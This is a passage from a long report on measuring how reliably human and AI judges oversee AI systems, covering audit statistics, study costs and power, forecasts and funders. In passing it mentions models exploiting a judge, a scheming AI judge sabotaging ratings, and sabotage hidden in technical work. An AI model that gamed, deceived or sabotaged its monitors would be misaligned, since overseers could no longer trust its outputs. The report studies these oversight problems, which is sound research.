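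Decomposition can also leave out the question that judges need to answer. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini sometimes divided a suspicious conversation into questions about its subject, such as gardening, with none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This assistance did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception tests.

### Correcting the AI's count

If a laboratory sends human judges only the cases on which the automated judge is uncertain, they never see the cases on which it is confidently wrong. A random audit includes both kinds of case, so the laboratory can use it to estimate how common confident errors are.

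To use an audit, the laboratory needs two measurements of the AI judge. Sensitivity is the share of faulty records that the AI flags. Specificity is the share of fault-free records that it correctly leaves unflagged. The AI's flags are therefore a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true fault rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true fault rate)

Rearranging this gives the true fault rate:

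true fault rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Medical researchers use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the AI flags 6 per cent of the 10,000 records, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. The true fault rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or about 4.5 per cent. Of the 600 flags, about 315 are real faults and 285 are false alarms, and the AI has missed another 135. With a specificity of 0.95, the same 600 flags would imply a fault rate of only about 1.5 per cent, and at 0.94, all 600 would be false alarms.

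The laboratory therefore has to measure specificity precisely. People would have to judge about 1,100 fault-free records to estimate a specificity of about 0.97 to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the true fault rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 6 per cent. An error in sensitivity matters less, because moving it from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers the estimated fault rate only from 5.3 to 3.9 per cent. But measuring sensitivity requires faulty records, and a random sample of 2,200 records would contain only about 100 of them.

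At that point the laboratory might do better to ignore the formula and count the faults its auditors found. With 2,200 labels, that count would be accurate to within about 0.9 points. The corrected figure would be accurate to within about 1.2 points, even if the AI had judged an unlimited number of records. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the corrected estimate is more precise than human labelling only for some combinations of the true rate and the AI's accuracy.

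The formula saves more work when the laboratory can reuse the audit. One audit can correct the AI judge's counts for many later batches, including records from other models, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as an advantage of the method. But those rates would change if a model were learning to exploit the judge, as happened in Google DeepMind's debate experiment when there was no critic.

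The correction also becomes unreliable when the AI is barely better than chance, because sensitivity and specificity then sum to little more than 1 and the formula divides by a number close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.95, a change of one point in the flagged rate would move the estimated fault rate by 20 points.

### When the auditors miss faults

These calculations treat the auditors' verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues state that they take human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

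Suppose instead that the auditors miss one fault in five. About 450 of the 10,000 records are faulty, and auditors who read them all would label 90 of the faulty records fault-free. The AI correctly flags about 63 of those 90, but these flags are counted as false alarms in the audit. The AI's specificity then appears to be 96.4 per cent instead of 97 per cent, and the formula gives a fault rate of 3.6 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent.

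The next table repeats the calculation for worse auditors. It assumes that they never mark a sound record as faulty, and that the AI is equally likely to flag a fault whether or not the auditors notice it.

| Share of faults the auditors miss | AI's apparent specificity | Corrected fault rate (true rate 4.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 2.2% |

The corrected rate is the one the auditors would have reported if they had read all 10,000 records themselves. The formula removes the AI's errors from the estimate but leaves the auditors' errors in. Labelling more records makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct those remaining errors.

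The errors are harder to notice when people and the AI miss the same faults. If the auditors missed exactly the faults that the AI missed, the laboratory would estimate the AI's sensitivity at 100 per cent and the fault rate at about 3.1 per cent. Judging by the raters whom Shi and colleagues assisted, showing auditors the AI's verdict before they decide would push them towards this result. An audit therefore needs people who judge without seeing that verdict.

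A laboratory can also correct for the faults its auditors miss if it knows how often they miss them. If they catch 80 per cent and raise no false alarms, it can divide the 3.6 per cent by 0.8 to get the true rate of 4.5 per cent. It could measure the catch rate by planting 100 known faults among the records. If the auditors found 80, their true catch rate would probably be between 72 and 88 per cent, and the fault rate between about 4.1 and 5.0 per cent, leaving aside other sources of uncertainty.

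So auditing may need only a few thousand human judgements, but the laboratory has to know how reliable they are. Testing auditors with planted faults could overstate their reliability if those faults are easier to spot than real ones. Faults should also be about as rare in the test as they are in the job. UK AISI warns that attention drifts when faults are rare, so auditors who catch 80 per cent of faults in a test where half the records are faulty may catch far fewer in a normal week.

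### If the models keep improving

A sceptic could accept all this and still expect the human contribution to shrink as AI improves, because routing can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5-mini answered 98.3 per cent correctly, compared with 81.7 per cent for people. Xu and colleagues left that set out of their routing experiment because there was too little to gain.

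Shi and colleagues also looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent, and rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because models already scored 95.8 per cent. Their estimate of how often people could correct the AI therefore comes from tasks chosen because AI does badly on them. Recchia and colleagues found no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who were simply told a leading model's answer, which also supports the sceptic.

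The usual argument for combining human and AI judges is that they make different kinds of error, so a less accurate person may catch what a more accurate model misses. Shi and colleagues found some evidence for this. They measured how strongly two judges' errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (the errors are unrelated) to 1 (the judges always fail together). The figure was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 paired with Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.41 for people paired with a model. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

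Some of the differences follow a pattern. Among household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. In reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly accused an AI assistant of deception 31 times when people did not, and people made the opposite mistake twice. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while Sonnet was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine technical work.

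Other differences may result more from the test's design than from human judgement. On questions about culture, people often corrected Sonnet when it had marked several answers as true. But 93 per cent of these questions had exactly one true answer, so anyone who usually chose just one would have done well. It is also unclear whether the differences will last, because all these results come from a few models at one stage of development.

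Jain and colleagues give two reasons for keeping people involved even if AI judges become more accurate. One is that a scheming AI judge could sabotage the ratings, whereas institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people. The other is that people are accurate by definition about what they prefer. A reader of the 2024 post disputed the second reason, pointing out that people's answers vary with context and that people sometimes reject their earlier answers on reflection.

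As models improve, the case for routing weakens more than the case for auditing. Routing helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. An auditor can be less accurate than the AI and still provide a useful estimate if the laboratory knows the auditor's error rates.

Auditing becomes harder as faults become rarer, because the auditors' false alarms begin to outnumber the real faults. If only 10 of the 10,000 records were faulty and auditors wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the sound ones, they would report about 100 faults that did not exist. Measuring that false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 fault-free records. Having other people recheck each reported fault would be much cheaper, but it would work only if they did not make the same mistakes as the auditors.

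## What human studies cost, and whether their results arrive in time

A study of human judges can cost from about $5 to several hundred dollars per verdict, depending on who the judges are and how long each case takes. It can also take a year or more to run and publish. AI developers release new models in the meantime, so a funder also has to consider whether the results will still be useful when they arrive.

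### What $2,000 can settle

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetorical devices sway the judges of debates about detective stories. They recruited 400 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant received $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work and another $0.50 for identifying the right culprit, so the participants cost at most $2,000 in total, before Prolific's fees.

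For that price they could show that four devices together shift verdicts, but not that any single one does. They put each device into 16 debates and planned for five judges per debate. The first speaker used the device in half of those debates and the second speaker used it in the other half, so each half had about 40 judges. Using a device gained a speaker 8.6 points on average, so the first speaker's win rate should be about 17 points higher in the half where the first speaker used it.

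Statisticians call the chance that a study detects a real effect its power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the two groups choose the first speaker, the study needs roughly this many people:

people per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure of 7.84 assumes 80 per cent power and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Across all four devices the shares were 67 and 50 per cent, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 130 people per group. A test of a single device with 40 people per group would have about 35 per cent power, so it would miss a real effect of this size nearly two times in three.

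Testing each of the four devices properly would take about 1,050 people and a little over $5,000. Liu and colleagues discarded 31 of their 400 submissions because the participants had failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. At that rate, they would have to recruit about 1,140 people to keep 1,050, which would cost $5,700.

Finding out which device works best would cost much more, because halving the difference between two groups quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The largest and smallest of the four estimates differed by four points. Confirming a difference that small between just those two devices would take about 4,600 people and cost about $23,000.

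Carro and colleagues, who compared debate with consultancy, calculated that they needed at least 200 participants and recruited 507. But their calculation assumed what psychologists would call a medium effect, which is a gap of about 25 points between two groups when the accuracy of right-or-wrong verdicts is near 50 per cent. Debate led consultancy by only nine points. Confirming a lead that small would take about 500 people in each group, but the two groups had only 92 and 80. At Liu and colleagues' rate of pay, the larger experiment would cost about $5,000.

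So the most common weakness of these studies, having too few participants, is cheap to fix, but having too little material is harder to fix. Liu and colleagues' judges read debates about only four stories, so adding judges would not show whether the results hold for other stories. Adding a story means paying staff to write or select it, check that the evidence supports both suspects, and generate debates about it.

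### Longer tasks and expert judges

The cost per verdict rises when judges have to investigate. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each reached verdicts on four questions by querying a language model. They were paid £18.16 each, or about £4.50 per verdict. They typically spent 29 minutes on the questions, 18 on a tutorial and 18 on tests of numeracy and reasoning, so more than half of the paid time went on tasks other than judging.

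The 106 freelancers in the main experiment received $17.50 a question, which took about 20 minutes to check, or $840 each for all 48, before bonuses. The first 67 could earn another $100 by explaining their answers. The other 39 received an extra $20 for reading the instructions and $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions. Based on these rates and the participants' scores, total pay was about $110,000 to $116,000, or roughly $22 for each of the 5,088 verdicts.

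Recchia and colleagues chose a sample of 106 people because a simulation suggested it would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of four questions in 48. Participants' scores varied so little that about 20 people would have been enough. Nearly everyone scored close to GPT-4's own 75 per cent, probably because they relied on its answers.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and their scores varied two to three times as much. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored below 60. If all the judges' scores had varied that much, the experiment would have needed about 45 people per group, close to the 53 it had. Researchers can't know how much judges' scores will vary until they test some, so a pilot with a dozen people could save tens of thousands of dollars.

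Repeating an experiment also costs money, but not doing so is risky. In the first wave of the main experiment, people who received GPT-4's list of points to investigate scored 72 per cent and the others scored 74. The difference was statistically significant, so the list appeared to make people worse judges. In the second wave, the group with the list scored 75 per cent and the others 74. Recchia and colleagues had changed the instructions and bonuses between the waves, so they can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or depended on the original instructions and bonuses. A funder who had paid only for the first wave would not have known that the result failed to reappear after a few small changes.

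When the judges are laypeople, somebody else has to establish the right answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in them. For the medical set, two clinicians reviewed each of 319 exam questions and GPT-4's answer to it, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The researchers flagged these as unreliable because either the key or the clinicians could have been wrong. The review took roughly 300 hours of clinicians' time and left 222 reliable questions.

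Other sets shrank in the same way. Of 187 worked solutions in mathematics and related subjects, 95 passed the researchers' checks. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited two programmers for each of about 650 problems in the programming set, and a university lecturer settled 32 disputed cases. In half of the problems, the programmers found faults even in GPT-4's argument for the correct verdict.

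Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended two contracts with Surge AI, worth $126,250 over two years, to produce data for Gabriel Recchia's experiments. It also recommended a two-year grant of $408,255 to Modulo Research for the research that Recchia led. The data contracts make up less than a quarter of the $534,505 total. Some of the grant may have gone to participants rather than salaries, but paying for participants or labels is still only part of the cost.

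None of these judges had to spend hours on a long record of an agent's work, as an auditor of AI research would. Anthropic paid the human researchers in its study of automated alignment research $150 an hour, which is one published rate for people who might do such audits. At that rate, 1,000 verdicts of three hours each would cost $450,000. With 500 verdicts under each of two conditions, and each verdict from a different person, a study could detect a difference of about nine percentage points.

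The next table adds the other main costs, based on the assumptions that two more experts check each case and that about three cases in ten are unusable, as in the medical set. The salaries are also assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1,000 verdicts, three hours each, at $150 an hour | $450,000 |
| Known answers | Two experts spend three hours on each of 145 cases, leaving about 100 | $130,500 |
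| Staff | Two researchers for a year, at $150,000 each | $300,000 |
| Total | | $880,500 |

Repeating the study on new material would add about $580,000, not counting the researchers' pay. Finding the experts could be harder than paying them. The 1,000 verdicts alone would take 3,000 hours, or 15 weeks for 25 people each working one day a week. Those verdicts would not be fully independent, because each person would give 40 of them, so one careless or gifted auditor would affect 40 results. Anthropic's 28 researchers had up to eight hours each, enough for only about 75 verdicts at three hours per verdict.

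Ethics review mostly adds time. The University of Buenos Aires' ethics committee approved Carro and colleagues' experiments, while Liu and colleagues' university decided their study did not need formal review. Testing a laboratory's own auditors would be more delicate, because employees may not feel free to refuse or to perform badly.

### From the first participant to publication

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the debates for Carro and colleagues, in November 2025. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted their paper for its 2026 meeting, and the extended version cites a web page they consulted on 6 October 2026. The work from the first debate to that version therefore took less than eleven months, during which Anthropic released at least three newer versions of Opus.

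A biology trial by Hong and colleagues had a similar delay. They tested whether AI models available in mid-2025 help novices with laboratory work. Although this trial studied assistance rather than judging, the logistics of a human trial are much the same. They ran it from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came out between the last session and publication.

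Other results have taken much longer. Recchia and colleagues showed their freelancers answers from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and their paper first appeared 25 months later, in July 2025. They had to write questions whose answers nobody could find by searching, have experts check them, and run two waves of participants. They then tried follow-up experiments with a model from August 2024. Waiting for a journal or conference doesn't explain most of the gap.

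A finding can reach the people who need it before it is published. A laboratory that runs its own experiment has the result as soon as the last participant finishes, and outside researchers can brief a laboratory months before a conference accepts their paper. Fewer people have checked these early results, so relying on them is riskier. Researchers can reduce that risk by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, as Liu and colleagues did, so that readers can see whether they chose the analysis after looking at the data.

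### Findings that expire and findings that may last

A delay matters less if the result will still hold for the next model. Many results will not, because they compare people with a particular system. For example, Recchia and colleagues selected the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* so that a January 2024 version of GPT-4 got 80 per cent of them wrong. A clinician and several models later judged whether GPT-4's answers were sound. The clinician was right 58 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, released a year after that version of GPT-4, was right 84 per cent of the time. Anyone planning to use clinicians as the experts in such a test would have needed new questions or better experts.

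Researchers could still use the data afterwards to test whether a method helps a layperson or a small model supervise a medium-sized model, since o3-mini or a group of clinicians could act as the expert. Human experts were still well ahead of every model in early 2025 at spotting flawed sentences in Lojban.

Advice to judges can also become outdated. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered correctly in 72 conversations even though the model's own answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, had pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that lies consistently or is consistently mistaken. A training course based on those conversations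 could make auditors overconfident within a few model releases.

Findings about how people handle evidence have a better chance of lasting. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers a $15 bonus for each right answer, but the freelancers still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Psychologists had described the same tendency, confirmation bias, decades before language models existed. A better model would give people different answers, but there is little reason to expect it to change this tendency.

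Some findings about the format of judging may also last. In the preliminary experiment, half of the participants read an argument for each possible answer before they questioned the model. The conversation then multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that accuracy comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. But Google DeepMind's 2024 study found a similar benefit when small AI models judged debates, and a pattern that appears with different judges and questions is less likely to depend on one model.

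Findings about pooling verdicts fall in between. The arithmetic of majority votes will not change, but how independent people's errors are depends on the people and the material. The small advantage of three-person juries in Carro and colleagues' experiments would disappear if a later model made arguments that fooled all three jurors in the same way.

Results from human studies would last longer if a model could learn to judge as the best people do. Recchia and colleagues tried this by training GPT-4o on 72 recorded research sessions from the two people who had scored highest without AI help. The trained model wrote similar research notes for new questions, but GPT-4o did no better with the notes than without them. For now, researchers have to test people again to learn whether a finding still holds.

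Repeating a study with a new model is affordable when the tasks are short. Liu and colleagues released all 68 of their debates, their questionnaire and their code, so another team could have a new model rewrite the debates, then show them to 400 new people for about $2,000 in pay. If the effect of the devices survived two or three such repeats, a designer could treat it as a fact about people. If the effect grew with each model, the repeats would be even more useful, because they would directly measure how much better models were getting at swaying their judges.

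### When a study is worth its cost

A funder can combine these considerations in a simple rule:

expected value = benefit × chance of changing a decision × chance of arriving in time − cost

Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two ways of auditing its AI agents, and the better one would save it $10 million in failed projects and repeated work. A study costs $300,000 and, if it arrives in time, has a 10 per cent chance of leading the laboratory to switch to the better choice. Its expected value is $1 million multiplied by the chance that it arrives in time, minus $300,000. The study therefore needs a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time to break even. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published an estimate of what better human judgement is worth to a laboratory.

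The next table varies the cost while keeping the benefit and the 10 per cent fixed. The quick study is roughly the enlarged version of Liu and colleagues' experiment, and its cost covers three months of a researcher's time and the platform's fees.

| Study | Cost | Chance of arriving in time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Quick online study | $50,000 | 5% |
| Study in the example | $300,000 | 30% |
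| Two-year programme, at the cost of Recchia's grant and contracts | $534,505 | 53% |
| Expert auditors judging long records | $880,500 | 88% |

An expert study looks poor in this comparison, but its chance of changing the decision need not be 10 per cent. A laboratory is more likely to act on evidence about people who do the same job as its own auditors than on evidence about online participants reading detective stories. If the expert study had a 25 per cent chance of changing the decision, it would break even with a 35 per cent chance of arriving in time. If the online study had only a 1 per cent chance of changing the decision, it would need a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time.

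The chance that a study changes a decision also depends on its sample size. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the effect exists, the study has 80 per cent power to detect it, and the laboratory would act on a positive result a quarter of the time. Multiplying the three gives the 10 per cent in the example. With 35 per cent power, the level in Liu and colleagues' tests of single devices, the chance falls to about 4.4 per cent, and the $300,000 study needs a 69 per cent chance of arriving in time. A funder that saves a few thousand dollars on participants can therefore waste most of the rest of the study's budget.

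The rule leaves out some ways a study can help or harm. A result that arrives too late for one decision may still inform the next, so late results are seldom worthless. A study can also change a decision for the worse. A laboratory that had read only the first wave of Recchia and colleagues' experiment might have stopped giving its reviewers lists of points to check, and another might trust its auditors too much because they did well on easy test cases.

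People who think a failure of oversight could be catastrophic will object that $10 million is far too low. But if the benefit is $10 billion, the $300,000 study breaks even when it has a 0.03 per cent chance of arriving in time. Almost any study would pass, so a funder couldn't use the rule to decide what to reject. A funder with a limited budget has to compare human studies with other safety research by expected benefit per dollar. When the benefit is very large on both sides, the comparison depends on which work is more likely to change a decision before it is made.

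### Fast and slow forecasts

The time available depends on how quickly AI systems take over the work in question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028, 17 months from now, for an automated AI researcher. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is strict, requiring an AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

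OpenAI's date is the company's target for one kind of system, and the survey is about a much broader kind, so both could turn out to be right. A funder can't learn from either when laboratories will settle how they check AI agents' research. But a funder who takes the 2028 target seriously should expect laboratories to make many of those choices in the next year or two, while one who expects slow progress can plan for several rounds of experiments.

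Suppose a funder considers two studies, each with a possible benefit of $10 million. The quick one costs $50,000, takes six months and has a 5 per cent chance of changing a decision. The long one, the expert study, costs about $880,000, takes two and a half years including recruitment and a pilot, and has a 20 per cent chance. If progress is fast, the quick study arrives in time nine times in ten and the long one never does. If progress is slow, both arrive in time. The table shows the expected value of each study, again with invented numbers.

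| Funder's probability of fast progress | Quick study | Long study |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $440,000 | $720,000 |
| 50% | $425,000 | $120,000 |
| 80% | $410,000 | −$480,000 |

The long study is the better choice only if the funder thinks fast progress is less than about 34 per cent likely. The quick study loses little value as that probability rises. Short timelines are therefore a reason to choose quick studies, but they don't by themselves justify funding no studies at all.

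Studies of human judges would still be useful after an automated researcher arrives, as long as people have to decide whether to trust its work, because they will face the most unfamiliar research in its first months of use.

A stronger objection is that the table counts researchers' salaries but not the other work they could have done, and skilled people may be scarcer than money if progress is fast. Carro and colleagues' paper has seventeen authors. If even two of them could otherwise have done work that a laboratory would certainly use, a $50,000 study could be a poor choice even though it passes the test.

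AI systems can take over some of this work, such as drafting questions and analysing results, but they can't make participants read faster. Carro and colleagues' discussion groups needed two to four people and a coordinator to meet at the same time, and a person who spends 20 minutes checking a legal claim will take about as long in 2028. As the rest of the work speeds up, recruiting people and waiting for their verdicts will take up a larger share of the schedule. Researchers could save time by keeping a panel of trained participants and an approved procedure ready, so that they can begin testing within days of a new model's release.

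If AI progress is slow, a study is more likely to finish in time but also more likely to examine the wrong systems. If the most important decisions are 20 years away, precisely measuring how well people audit the agents of 2026 may be of little use by then. A funder who expects slow progress has good reason to pay for findings about people, reusable test material and researcher training, and to postpone the most expensive experiments until AI systems resemble the ones that matter. The $880,500 study could therefore be a poor purchase if progress is very slow. It would also be a poor purchase if progress is fast, because its results would arrive too late.

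## Who pays and hires in 2026, and what could come first

A good study of how reliably humans judge AI costs between about $50,000 and $900,000. In 2026, governments, charities and AI companies have announced more than $200 million for research on AI and its effects. Studies of human judgment could still be short of money if the large funds are for other subjects or have stopped taking applications.

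### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by the time the first 60 awards were announced. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had expert reviewers assess the full proposals.

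According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 (roughly $600,000). These sums suit research on judges, since the smallest would pay for a quick online experiment, the average for a two-year programme like Gabriel Recchia's, and the largest for a study of expert auditors.

The 41 shortlisted projects that received nothing suggest that good work went unfunded, because the institute had already checked their relevance and feasibility and the ability of each team. The low success rate is less convincing evidence, since many of the 800 applications may have been weak. OpenAI gave the fund £5.6 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money would increase the number of vetted, high-quality projects in the round, which implies that such projects were waiting for money.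 But the fund covers subjects from cryptography to economics, so an overall shortage of money may not extend to studies of how reliably humans judge AI.

The institute describes three of the winning projects, none of which measures how well people judge AI. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are working on rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are working on making training more predictable.

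Other winners have described their awards. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two: a mathematical model of how training produces dangerous systems, and a project led by John Duchi on what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. The ELLIS Institute (2026) will employ five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them.

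Of these six projects, only Duchi's directly addresses how reliable human verdicts are, and it may not involve any experiments with people. The six are not a random sample of the 60, and the institute lists cognitive science among the fields it funded, so there could well be more projects on human judges. A funder would need to check all 60 before concluding that the Alignment Project had neglected the subject.

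There is better evidence of a gap in timing. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open in the summer. By mid-August, the institute was no longer taking applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

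At the end of May, the UK AI Security Institute's Grants page listed only two older schemes. One had closed after choosing 20 projects. The other, the Challenge Fund, dates from March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. That amount would cover several rounds of online experiments but not a large study of experts.

Meanwhile, the institute was trying to attract researchers to the subject. Its staff include Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on the alignment team, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who is one of its research directors. They planned a half-day workshop in 2026 with colleagues at Harvard, Edinburgh and New York University, and described it as "a call to arms" for cognitive scientists. Two of its four questions are about judges, namely how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and what human feedback measures.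 The closing session was to include advice on getting money from the institute, but in August the Alignment Project was closed to applicants.

### Sampura Research

One new organisation, Sampura Research, does have substantial money for this subject. The non-profit combines human and AI judges and is hiring its first technical staff in London. Its founder, Rishub Jain, worked on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, before joining the company's safety team in 2023. He and colleagues then found that sending uncertain cases to people made fact-checking slightly more accurate.

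According to a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit, the small gain discouraged some of the team. Jain thought there was much more to find, but his colleagues disagreed, so he left the team and continued in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself. He left DeepMind in May 2026. He had asked Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, for a small sum to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, a programme officer there, encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal.

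The founders say the resulting grant totals $11 million, with $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged. NDTV Profit reports $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged, for 18 months of work. The amounts match if the founders rounded to the nearest million. The periods would also match if the pledged money were for the last six months, but this is a guess.

Either way, the sum is large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated in July 2025 that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Sampura now has nearly that much for one line of research, about 20 times what Open Philanthropy recommended for Recchia's experiments.

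Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, think that most researchers in scalable oversight accept that people are important but use language models in their place. Models make experiments faster and cheaper, and many researchers expect people to matter less as AI improves. Jain and Jacob expect people to have strengths that complement AI's for many years. They left Google DeepMind to pursue this on a scale they thought impossible inside a larger laboratory.

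They also argue that trusted people add a layer of defence that fails independently of the AI. But human and AI errors partly overlapped in the tests by Shi and colleagues, so people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than they would if the errors were independent.

For the first six months, Sampura plans to build better judges and a public leaderboard that compares hybrid judges with people and AI models working alone. The leaderboard should show where human input helps most. The founders then want AI laboratories to use the judges in training, testing and monitoring, perhaps after trials with independent evaluators. They also plan a product that lets ordinary people report when an AI agent is going wrong.

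#### What the leaderboard would have to measure

One commenter on the founders' plan thought that a leaderboard hard enough to expose the weaknesses of leading models would take a lot of manual work. A rough calculation supports this. If a hybrid judge changed one in 20 of the AI's verdicts and was one percentage point more accurate overall, the leaderboard would need about 3,900 cases with known answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain.

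If two experts at $150 an hour spent half an hour on each case, the answers would cost $585,000. If they spent three hours on each, the answers would cost $3.5 million, about half of Sampura's first-year budget. Sampura could save money by using existing tests, but leading models already do well on many of them.

The commenter also asked how Sampura would score questions of value. The founders want to cover cultural bias, unsafe conversations with children and dependence on AI companions, and reasonable people disagree about all three. A leaderboard that treated the majority's verdict as correct would mark a thoughtful minority as wrong. Sampura could instead report how often a judge agrees with each group, but then there might be no single winner.

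The people who define the test may also define it badly. The founders acknowledge that even a perfect judge can apply a faulty specification. They plan to improve specifications later by the same method, making repeated changes and keeping those that raise the score. The commenter replied that the score might have the same fault as the specification it was meant to improve. This objection is serious because a developer who trains on the leaderboard's winning judge would build any such fault into the model.

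The same commenter saw a conflict between two of the founders' aims. They want to help safety more than AI capabilities, but they also want their methods to work on ordinary capability tests. A judge that recognises good code can help a developer train an AI to program better as well as to be more honest. Someone could still support the work if it advanced oversight and capability together, but claiming that it advances both is weaker than claiming that safety gains most.

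In the AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Sarah Myers West, who helps direct the policy research centre, objects that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. She compares AI evaluation with medicine, where researchers test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. She wants tests that match the different ways people use AI.

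The results so far support her. People were better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at refusing unsafe household instructions but worse at finding sabotage in technical work. A laboratory needs to know about this difference, which an average of the two results would hide. Sampura could meet much of this objection by publishing separate results for each use and not declaring an overall winner.

### Laboratory money and laboratory posts

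Anthropic has promised outside researchers far more money than Coefficient Giving has given Sampura, but for a different subject. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects. Its priorities include retraining workers and sharing the benefits of AI. An experiment on whether people can spot a misleading safety report would not fit that purpose.

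Some studies of how well people judge AI might still qualify for Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, which invites field experiments on which ways of working with AI help people develop expertise. A researcher could propose to measure whether accountants who check an AI's work every day become better or worse at finding its mistakes. The result would help employers and show how skill at checking AI changes over time, which short online experiments cannot do. One per cent of the fund would pay for three programmes the size of Recchia's.

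Accepting money from AI companies has drawbacks. In an essay for the *New York Times*, three social scientists argued that cuts to American government funding and rising spending by AI companies are drawing researchers away from universities. They think the companies are more interested in smoothing the transition to an AI economy than in questioning it. The conflict of interest is more direct for research on human judges, because a company might fund a study that finds its own reviewers miss half of the faults in its models.

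OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence how the institute selects projects. Having a public body choose the projects gives researchers some protection, but they may still avoid unwelcome questions if they hope for a job at a laboratory or need access to its models. Funders can reduce this risk by requiring the laboratory to agree before the experiment begins that the researchers may publish whatever they find.

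Laboratories can also employ researchers directly, as OpenAI set out to do in 2019. Anthropic has economists and social scientists at the Anthropic Institute, which it set up to tell the public what the company learns about the effects of advanced AI. But job titles are a poor guide to whether a laboratory takes human error seriously. A social scientist at the Institute may never study how Anthropic's own reviewers work, and an engineer with no training in psychology could decide what those reviewers see.

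A laboratory could give one person responsibility for measuring its reviewers' errors and the authority to change how they work. At an assumed salary of $150,000, that person would cost less than many grants and would have access to unreleased models and real reviewers. But the employer could keep the results private or end the work. Jain's experience shows that a team can lose interest after one modest result, although an outside group with 18 months of funding is not very secure either.

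### Five uses of the next grant or post

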